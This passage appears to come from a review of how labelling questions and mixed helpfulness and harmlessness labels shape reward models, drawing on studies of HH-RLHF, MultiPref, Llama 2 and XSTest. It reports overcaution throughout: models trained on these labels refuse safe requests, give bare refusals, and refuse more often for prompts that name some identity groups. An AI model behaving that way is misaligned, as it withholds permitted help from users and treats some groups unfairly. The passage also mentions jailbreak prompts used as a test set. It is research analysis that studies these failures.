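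In a smaller check, whether people judged compliance or violation made no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring about the reversed harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF, although the participants had no motive comparable to red-teaming.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against held-out normative labels. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. They lost as much accuracy as they would have from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. On comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while using a larger model with the descriptive labels improved it by 2.1%. These models were small by current standards, but a larger one would still have learned from labels that were too harsh.

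The exact rates probably don't apply to other datasets, because the researchers chose items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present and recruited everyone through Mechanical Turk.

A more basic limit is that these are yes/no labels, which depend on each person's threshold for calling something a violation. If reading the code only made people less willing to say "violation", every item would shift in the same direction and the order of any two items could stay the same. Pairwise labels, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them, would then hardly change. The experiment shows that a question can change labels a great deal, but not how often a new question would reverse a preference between two chatbot answers.

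### How often people change their minds

People sometimes reverse their preferences even when the question stays the same, so any effect of changing the question has to be measured against that baseline. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) provides one such baseline. Its participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, where only one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

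The ten people preferred the same response the second time in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". A move to "about the same" counted as a change. The margin of error for 75 judgments is roughly 11 points either way, and larger if we account for the judgments coming from only ten people.

Even so, the figure is a useful baseline. If each answer independently matches a stable preference four times in five, two answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So if labellers answer two different questions and their answers agree 68% of the time, changing the question may have had no effect.

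Different annotators also disagree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) measures this with a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. It was 0.39 for HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each response for overall helpfulness. Preferences diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

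Small changes to the items can also change the labels people give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports a survey of 15 people in which harm ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale between two wordings of the same prompt. The survey included only two pairs of prompts, and only one of the shifts was statistically significant.

### Several questions about the same pair

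MultiPref allows a more direct test because its annotators judged which response in each pair was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, and also gave an overall preference. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied cases where one response is better on at least one of these three attributes and worse on none. They compared the results of taking the attribute labels from the annotator who gave the overall preference with the results of taking them from the other three annotators.

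On the 2,707 judgments where both sources gave a clear winner, an annotator's overall preference contradicted their own attribute labels only 16 times (0.6%), but contradicted the average of the other annotators' labels 780 times (28.8%). The gap was similar when the comparison used one other annotator instead of an average. When the attributes don't conflict, who answers evidently matters much more than whether the question is about the attributes or the overall preference.

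The 0.6% figure probably makes repurposing look better than it is. An annotator who answers four questions about a pair in one sitting may keep the answers consistent, or may form an overall impression first and let it influence the answers. The test also excludes every pair on which the attributes conflict, which is where repurposing does the most damage.

Pan and colleagues provide some evidence on conflicts from HUMAINE, a preference dataset with US and UK participants. For each comparison, people picked an overall winner and judged four criteria: task performance, communication style, how well the interaction flowed, and "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The criteria gave a clear winner in 78% of 30,425 comparisons, and the overall choice contradicted that winner in under 1% of the cases where people named an overall winner. The other 22% of comparisons include ties as well as conflicts.

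In 238 comparisons, one response won on safety and the other won on all three remaining criteria. The counts that Pan and colleagues give for different decision rules imply that people named an overall winner in 225 of these cases, and that in 211 of those (94%) they chose the response that had lost on safety.

A developer who reused HUMAINE's overall labels as safety labels would therefore get nearly all of these pairs backwards, and would probably not notice, because the pairs make up less than 1% of the dataset. It is unclear how serious the reversals would be, because the criterion combines safety with trust and ethics, and a response could lose on it without being dangerous. Conflicts could be much more common in a dataset with more harmful requests.

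### Asking about errors

If an overall preference is a poor measure of a particular quality, a natural remedy is to ask about that quality directly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well this works in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs, mostly from language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important.

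Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less, so a high overall score is a poor guide to whether a response is true. The scores contain almost no information about harm, because fewer than 1% of outputs had a harmful error.

The direct question about factual errors had problems of its own. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write in a cautious or an assertive style, and collected labels on 1,500 new outputs. The researchers also checked a subset themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error:

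| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in exactly the reverse order from the researchers. The labelling question did not cause this, since the instructions defined a factual error and told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 outputs per style, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. A developer who chose these labels because they were explicitly about factual accuracy would partly be training a model to sound confident.

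Workers also let one judgment affect another. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

The order of questions may matter too. Workers who checked for errors before giving an overall score gave scores that tracked the errors more closely than those of people who gave only a score. Hosking and colleagues call this priming. Some of the closer match could arise because the same people supplied both the error labels and the scores, which made a very large difference in MultiPref. The average scores, which don't have this problem, changed only slightly. Falcon 40B narrowly led MPT 30B among people who gave only a score, and MPT 30B led among those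 who had looked for errors first.

### Ratings and rankings

A developer can ask which of two responses is better, or ask for a score for each and compare the scores. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of label from people for 500 pairs of responses by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Both sets of instructions named the same qualities, including accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The two methods gave the same result on only 41% of pairs, which Bansal and colleagues call an inconsistency problem.

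Much of the inconsistency comes from ties. On 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, a mismatch that a seven-point scale easily produces. The methods picked opposite winners on 14% of pairs. Where both picked a winner, they agreed 66% of the time, close to the 68% for people who answered the same question twice.

Bansal and colleagues report a better baseline, the agreement between one annotator's rankings and the majority of three others. It was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring ratings against rankings in the same way gives 63.1%. The comparison is rough, but these human labels provide no evidence that switching between ratings and rankings adds to the usual disagreement between people.

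Their second experiment is better evidence of a real difference. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses directly with those of a reference model, the rankings model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the rankings model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5 for the ratings model. Random disagreement could shrink both gains, but it would not obviously remove one model's lead over the other.

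The format of the question also affects model judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used four open models from 2024 as judges. They rewrote responses that a judge had rejected, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored responses separately.

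Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. Separate scores correctly gave ties for 85–93% of these pairs, while pairwise judges called a tie for only 2–7%. Scores aren't necessarily the better choice, though, because a method that produces so many ties is harder to mislead with style but may also miss small, real differences. More important for reuse, a forced choice between equally good responses still produces a label, and that label may reflect only style.

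### Instructions and training

Developers often have more control over the instructions than over who does the labelling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition.

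Pairs of annotators agreed 73.9% of the time under the personal question, 72.5% with the short definition, and 93.7% with the detailed guidelines. Without detailed guidelines, the more official wording had no visible effect on agreement. Anthropic left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined, so the HH-RLHF labels probably record personal opinions, regardless of how the question was worded.

Higher agreement would not necessarily make such labels easier to reuse, because guidelines get people to apply one policy consistently. If a second developer has a different policy, the labels' errors will be systematic. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide in advance whether to record a range of opinions or a single standard, and should say which.

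Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, compared changing the question with training the labellers. Their participants judged short paths of a vehicle on a grid, where each move loses a point, each coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. A path can be judged by the total points collected along it or by how far it departs from the best possible moves. The two methods give different results for a path that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, and an algorithm that learns from the labels has to assume that labellers used one or the other.

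Teaching people either method, with worked examples and practice, clearly moved their labels towards it. Each group had ten people. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels slightly, but statistically significantly, towards adding up points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved labels less, in the intended direction, and the shift was not significant. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

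A question can also shift labels in a direction its designers did not intend. In a version of the task with random teleports, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. Labels shifted significantly only towards judging the quality of the decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage. When people trained in one game and then labelled paths in another, the training carried over for adding up points but not for the harder method. People who had learned the harder method also reported more trouble staying focused.

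Language models now supply many labels, and a written rule can change their judgments substantially. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a 2026 model, 200 pairs in which each response was better on some criteria and worse on others, showing each pair in both orders. When the instructions did not say how to weigh the criteria, the model picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it had used to decide. When the instructions said to pick a response only if it was no worse on any criterion, the model never picked a winner. The output format also changed, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

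Other models followed the same kind of rule less reliably. Six open models, run without step-by-step reasoning, were given the exact result for each criterion and told explicitly not to decide by majority. They still picked winners in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same response in both orders, that response had won on more criteria. A dataset's documentation could therefore include the exact labelling question and still misdescribe the standard used to produce the labels.

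## Training experiments that mix helpful and harmless labels

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels in its training data. They built training sets of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Because every set was the same size, differences in accuracy could not come from having more data. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out pairs from both parts of HH-RLHF.

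### Changing the proportions

Reward models trained on only one part of the data did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models must have learned a rule that works for one question and usually gives the wrong answer to the other. In the earlier measurement formula, q is below one half on these pairs.

The difference in prompts between the two parts is another possible cause, besides the labelling question. A model trained only on harmlessness labels learns almost entirely from hostile requests, for which labellers usually preferred a refusal. If it applies that preference to a request for a recipe, it will favour the evasive answer, even though no labeller judging the harmlessness of recipes would have chosen it.

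Mixing the labels mostly solved the problem for large models. Their average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply once the training set contained some labels of each kind, and stayed nearly flat across a wide range of proportions. For small models, average accuracy rose gradually to a distinct peak near an even mix, so the proportions mattered more.

Bai and colleagues also kept all the data and changed how much each harmlessness label counted in the loss:

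total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss.

Raising λ, the weight on each harmlessness comparison, from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. The data had roughly 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so helpfulness gets about 69% of the total weight at λ = 1 and about 18% at λ = 10. Average accuracy on the two tests was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1, probably because those values weight the two objectives more equally.

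Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward models in effect classify each prompt and then apply the matching standard. Larger models would then cope better with mixed labels because they are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. A separate experiment in the same paper makes this plausible. The researchers scored prompts by how unusual a model's internal activity was compared with its activity on helpfulness data. With no harmful examples, the best scoring method ranked a random harmlessness prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the figure for the largest model was 94%.

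The held-out pairs came from the same two sources as the training data, so a large model's good accuracy on both tests is weak evidence of how well it would handle harmful requests that look like ordinary ones.

Models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, meaning that the difference between two answers' scores accurately predicted how likely a labeller was to pick the higher-scoring one. Models trained on both helpful and harmless labels were slightly underconfident, because their score differences were a little too small for how often labellers picked the higher-scoring answer.

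### Why the policies refused too much

An accurate reward model did not guarantee a good assistant. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for instance recommending therapy if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. The policies' scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the normal range.

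How the workers chose responses helps explain this. If a worker picks an answer that explains how to rob a store over one that only says "I can't answer that", the reversed label rewards the refusal. A policy can then score very well by recognising harmful requests and repeating one short sentence, which is much easier to learn than giving good advice on thousands of subjects.

More labels of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a role they called "hostage negotiator". A reward model needs comparisons between explained and bare refusals to learn that the explained ones are better. The worked example with three answers relied on such comparisons, but they were scarce in the red-teaming data because workers steered the conversations towards bad answers. The labels therefore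 contained plenty of information about what to avoid but very little about the best way to respond.

When early versions of the task asked workers to pick the less harmful response, some found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour, and they often made labelling errors. Bai and colleagues concluded that the task would need clearer instructions.

The researchers partly solved the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but this did not change the reward for a bare refusal of a hostile prompt. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they still preferred policies trained only for helpfulness to those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the helpfulness-only policies were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour.

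### Pooling labels that do not conflict

Pooling labels from different questions does not necessarily make a reward model worse. When Bai and colleagues added summarization labels to the chat labels, their large reward models lost no accuracy on either kind of label.

This was an easy case for two reasons. A better summary is rarely a worse answer by the standards of the chat data, so the labels were unlikely to conflict. The researchers also phrased every summarization example as a user asking for a summary of an article, so the prompt always showed which question the label answered. Either feature might have been enough to prevent damage. Separating their effects would require summaries of the same articles labelled under two conflicting questions, such as "which is more complete?" and "which is shorter?"

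### Removing the clue in the prompt

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the prompt does not reveal which question the labeller answered. They used the version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-3.5 had relabelled half the data. When GPT-3.5 and the original worker answered the same question, they agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers.

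The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, into three reward models: one trained on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. They tested the models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. One is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, they had one safe response and one that complied, taken from ChatGPT and Claude.

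The helpful-only model gave the unsafe response the higher score on 52.4% of the jailbreak prompts, the harmless-only model on 3.7% and the combined model on 25.1%. On the ordinary helpfulness test, their accuracies were 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2%. Mixing the labels lowered helpfulness accuracy by about four points compared with the helpful-only model. A shortage of safety data is unlikely to explain the combined model's errors on the jailbreak prompts, because it was trained on as many harmlessness labels as helpfulness labels.

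The harmless-only model scored at chance on helpfulness, whereas Bai and colleagues' equivalent scored far below chance. The relabelling probably accounts for much of the difference. It gave the harmless-only model examples of ordinary questions as well as hostile ones, and the instructions to GPT-3.5 listed "inappropriate and unhelpful" responses among the harmful ones. If so, part of the extreme conflict in the original data came from the prompts rather than the two labelling questions.

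Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these rewards. The jailbreak rate measures how often a reward model scores the unsafe answer higher when given two existing answers. How often a policy would produce the unsafe answer also depends on the starting model, the training prompts and how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. The 25.1% figure applies to the relabelled data, not to HH-RLHF as released.

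### Learning a distribution instead of a score

The same paper proposes distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible values instead of one score. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The chance that response a beats response b is then

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimizes −log of this probability for the response the labeller picked, much as Bradley–Terry training does. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values, so the distribution need not be bell-shaped.

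The pattern of a response's wins can reveal the spread of its scores. A mediocre response loses to strong opponents and beats weak ones, while a response that ranks first under one question and last under the other wins about half the time against strong and weak opponents alike. The second pattern fits a wide distribution of scores but no single score.

To test a whole dataset for hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

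r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²),

with the variance taken across responses. A value near 1 means that the text of the prompt and response accounts for nearly all the variation in value. The mean-and-variance model gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

Both versions detected the mixing, but they gave very different values for the same data, so no particular value of r² marks a dataset as mixed. The researchers could see the drop because they could compare the combined data with its separate parts. A developer who inherits a merged dataset without source tags cannot make that comparison. Disagreement between labellers who answered the same question would also lower r².

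The distribution can also be used to make the reward risk-averse, by replacing the mean with the 1% quantile, roughly the value a response would have under the least favourable circumstances. In an invented example, a safe answer has μ = 0 and σ = 0.5, while a jailbroken one has μ = 1 and σ = 2. The jailbroken answer wins 69% of comparisons, but its 1% quantile is about −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the safe answer, so the safe answer gets the higher risk-averse reward.

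| Reward model trained on the combined labels | Unsafe answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model had roughly half the standard model's jailbreak rate, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The risk-averse mean-and-variance model got only nine more prompts right than the standard model, too few to be confident of a real improvement. Both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model when they used the mean instead, so the benefit comes from the risk aversion.

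It is less clear why caution should favour safety in general. If labellers rank a refusal first under one question and last under the other, it is as disputed as a compliant answer, and a rule that penalizes disputed answers could penalize both equally. The formula also treats the values of two responses as independent, although changing the question would tend to raise one and lower the other. The method worked on most of these jailbreaks, but nothing in its mathematics gives harmlessness priority.

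### The two reward models in Llama 2

*Llama 2*, Meta's paper on the chat model it released in July 2023, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta used two because it might be hard for one model to do well on both, and it tested each on the other's data. The paper also gives results for SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model from the group behind Stanford Human Preferences.

| Test labels | Safety model | Helpfulness model | SteamSHP-XL |
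|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, safety | 64.5% | 62.8% | 43.8% |
| Meta, helpfulness | 56.2% | 63.2% | 52.8% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 74.7% | 71.0% | 34.2% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 55.4% | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| OpenAI summaries | 71.7% | 75.5% | 54.7% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 65.2% | 80.0% | 75.7% |

SteamSHP-XL's 34.2% accuracy on the harmless part is the same kind of reversal that Bai and colleagues found. A developer who took its 66.8% accuracy on the helpful part as a sign of general quality would have a reward model that scores the wrong response higher in about two thirds of the red-teaming pairs.

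Meta's helpfulness model was nearly as accurate as its safety model on safety labels, but the safety model was much less accurate than the helpfulness model on helpfulness labels. A likely reason is that the helpfulness model's training data included a substantial amount of safety and outside data, while only 10% of the safety model's data was about helpfulness.

The averages also understate the gap, because many pairs were close calls on which every model did poorly. On helpfulness pairs where the labeller called one answer "significantly better", the helpfulness model was right 80.7% of the time and the safety model 64.6%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the helpfulness model was right 89.9% of the time and the safety model 94.3%.

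Even the 10% of helpfulness data improved the safety model's accuracy, particularly on pairs in which both answers were safe. Safety labels contain little information about which of two safe answers is better, and the same lack of information led Bai and colleagues' policies to give bare refusals.

About half of the 2.9 million comparisons that Meta lists came from outside, including HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences and a million comparisons from the question site StackExchange. Meta first used them while waiting for its own labels, then kept them because it saw no "negative transfer" (loss of accuracy from the outside data). The paper gives no figures for training with and without them. Meta's experience is some evidence that a developer with plenty of its own labels can safely add outside ones, but little evidence about what happens when a developer has only outside ones.

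For training the policy, Meta combined the two scores with a rule:

- use the safety score if the prompt has a tag marking it as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the safety score is below 0.15;
- otherwise use the helpfulness score.

The tag restores some of the information that a merged dataset discards. The 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. If a disguised request is untagged and the response isn't flagged, the response earns a reward for helpfulness alone. On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not count, so the rule does not directly reward useful refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a later OpenAI scheme that also scores safety and helpfulness separately but gives a low reward to a safe answer that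 doesn't help.

### Whether larger and newer models remove the conflict

Larger models lose less accuracy from mixing, but the conflict persists. In the closest recent replication, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using six small base models, three random seeds, and helpful, harmless or mixed labels.

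In the SmolLM2 family, mixing the labels lowered held-out accuracy less in larger models, as Bai and colleagues also found. The mixed model was about six points less accurate than the single-question models on their own data at 135 million parameters, but only about one point less accurate at 1.7 billion. The older GPT-2 family showed no such trend, with gaps of roughly three to six points at every size.

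A one-point gap suggests that the problem is nearly solved, but tests from other sources give a different picture. These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, where a coin flip would score 50%:

| Test | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.0% | 99.7% | 69.0% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 16.3% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Do Not Answer (requests a model should refuse) | 13.5% | 91.7% | 41.2% |
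| XSTest, prompts to refuse | 12.8% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts with alarming words | 95.6% | 4.4% | 68.1% |

The mixed model nearly matched the harmless-only model on some kinds of harmful request but was worse than chance on another. It also preferred the refusal on almost a third of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Held-out accuracy alone would not have revealed these results.

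Increasing the size of the mixed SmolLM2 model improved its accuracy on dangerous requests much more than on harmless prompts with alarming words. As the model grew from 135 million to 360 million and then 1.7 billion parameters, its accuracy on the dangerous requests rose from 15% to 36% to 69%, while its accuracy on the harmless prompts rose from 66% to 67% to 68%.

Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that the harmless-only models are more robust to deceptive prompts needs more caution. These models did better than the helpful-only ones on tests in which an attractive answer fails to follow the instructions, but they were right on only 18% of the pairs in an easy test of ordinary instruction-following. A tendency to rate full, polished answers lower would produce both results.

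The researchers also looked for the conflict inside the networks by identifying the neurons, or individual computing units, that were most active on each kind of data. The helpful-only and harmless-only models shared about half of these neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model reduced its accuracy by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those specific to either helpfulness or harmlessness had little effect.

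They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-question model into the mixed model. On safety tests, activity from the two models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions, whereas copying randomly chosen neurons more often pushed it in the same direction. The pattern was barely visible on helpfulness tests. This supports the idea that the two questions compete for the same parts of a small network, though a larger network might have room to keep them apart.

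The largest of these models has about one thirtieth as many parameters as Bai and colleagues' largest, so the exact losses probably don't apply to a current frontier system. More capacity should help when the prompt contains a subtle clue about which standard applies. It cannot help a model infer which question the labellers were asked when neither the prompt nor the responses indicate it, which is the situation Siththaranjan and colleagues created. Bai and colleagues expected some real tension between helpfulness and harmlessness to remain even as larger models reduced it.

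Different kinds of experiments on larger models suggest the same thing. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, found that among the strongest models, those that did well on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. The benchmark was designed so that harmless answers would not sacrifice helpfulness, so a simple preference for refusing should not have been enough to do well. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright when asked for sexually explicit writing. With equal weights, it declined the explicit content but offered a romantic scene instead. This is only one example, but it shows that the weight still affects how a recent model refuses.

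Two other 2026 papers varied the fine-tuning examples and did not use a reward model. *DataRx* (2026) changed the share of safety data while training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. Adding more supposedly safe examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe, which the paper attributes to noisy or poor examples.

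*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a remedy similar to Bai and colleagues' extra helpfulness prompts. It added one harmless prompt, worded like an attack, for every harmful one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. Refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, so the model still refused many requests that it should have answered. The success rate of attacks from one test set rose from 2–3% to 5–8%.

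Developers can also add the missing comparisons to the preference data. The safety data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pair a safe answer with an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a useful answer with an unnecessary refusal when the prompt is safe. A reward model trained on these pairs can't do well by always favouring refusal. However, the pairs for harmful prompts don't compare two safe answers, so they don't directly teach the reward model that an explained refusal is better than a curt one.

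## Audits of what reused datasets contain

In an audit, researchers examine a dataset's prompts, responses and labels directly, whereas training experiments measure the dataset's effect on a model. Anyone reusing a public dataset can audit it before training on it, even if the original labellers are no longer available.

### What workers chose as "harmless"

Chehbouni and colleagues read the "chosen" conversations in the harmless part of HH-RLHF. They developed categories from 400 conversations, then used them to sort a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 in the dataset. They checked only whether the model had refused to go along with the provocation, and did not dispute what each worker had considered harmful.

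| Category | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons, or explained why the request was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense, repeating the query or not understanding it |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request, or expressed harmful opinions about a group |

In one conversation from the dataset, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The response labelled harmless asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to choose from instead. The rejected response suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The worker may well have picked the less harmful response, but an assistant should not give either one.

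Harmful chosen responses do the most damage when developers fine-tune a model to imitate them, as they usually do before DPO. If the sample is representative, imitating every chosen response in HH-RLHF means training on about 18,600 harmful conversations and only about 5,000 acceptable ones from the harmless part. The harmful ones would make up about one in nine training examples across the helpful and harmless parts.

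Workers understandably preferred a confused answer to a toxic one, so the labels also train the reward model to give higher scores to unhelpful responses, both confused answers and bare refusals.

The paper's authors did the coding, and only one judged each conversation. When they coded 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, which is moderate agreement. The totals hardly changed, with 54 acceptable conversations in one round and 60 in the other, so the overall shares are more trustworthy than any single classification. The shares also describe whole conversations, some of which contain harmful replies that came before the one the worker picked, so the harmful share among the chosen replies alone could be lower.

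Other safety datasets have the same problem to different degrees. BeaverTails' annotators judged 45% of its preferred answers harmful, but they also labeled each answer safe or unsafe, so a developer can remove the unsafe ones before using the rest as examples. HH-RLHF has no such labels. It also doesn't record how serious each request was, though its red-teaming prompts range from a question about alphabet soup to requests for help with violent crimes.

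### Models trained on those choices

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO. They chose these older models because none had extensive safety training, so any refusals would probably come from HH-RLHF. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered dataset without prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "older".

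The researchers tested them on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound alarming. The versions trained only on the helpful part refused at most 1.4% of either kind of prompt.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 61.2% | 49.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
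| Pythia 2.8B | 44.2% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 26.0% | 21.4% |

The harmless part did make the models safer by this measure. In a separate test, the researchers had each model continue each toxic sentence 25 times. GPT-2 Large produced toxic text at least once for 54% of the sentences after training on the helpful part, and for 16% after training on the full data. But training on the full data also made it refuse a third of the safe prompts.

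Some of these refusals resemble the confused responses in the data. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data generated an apology for not understanding the question and a request to rephrase it. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. Every run included fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, so the experiment can't show which stage caused the models to respond this way.

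Refusal rates also varied between identity groups. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the prompts containing "African American" and 88% of those containing "Hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". In the training data, "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part. This suggests the models learned to treat some identity terms as signs of a harmful request.

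The filtered runs partly support that explanation. Filtering removed only about 4% of the dataset, yet it lowered refusals of safe prompts for nearly every identity term. But it also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, and Pythia did not improve on XSTest's safe prompts.

The exact rates depend on crude scoring, because the researchers counted any response containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. This method counts apologies for not understanding as refusals and misses refusals worded differently. The models are also small and old, though Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed-label reward models from 2026 also favoured refusing many harmless prompts.

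About half of the 100 citing papers in Chehbouni and colleagues' survey mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, treating it as a consequence of making models safer rather than a possible result of poor data or oversimplified objectives. Some of the trade-off is real, since an assistant can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But refusing a harmless question because it contains the word "Hispanic" makes a model less helpful without making it safer. The sample came from Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which favours highly cited papers, so the survey may miss more recent critical work.

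### Extracting readable features from labels

Reading thousands of conversations is slow, and readers may overlook patterns they don't expect. Movva and colleagues automated part of the work with a three-step method and applied it to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, the Reddit comments in Stanford Human Preferences, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open model.

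1. They convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
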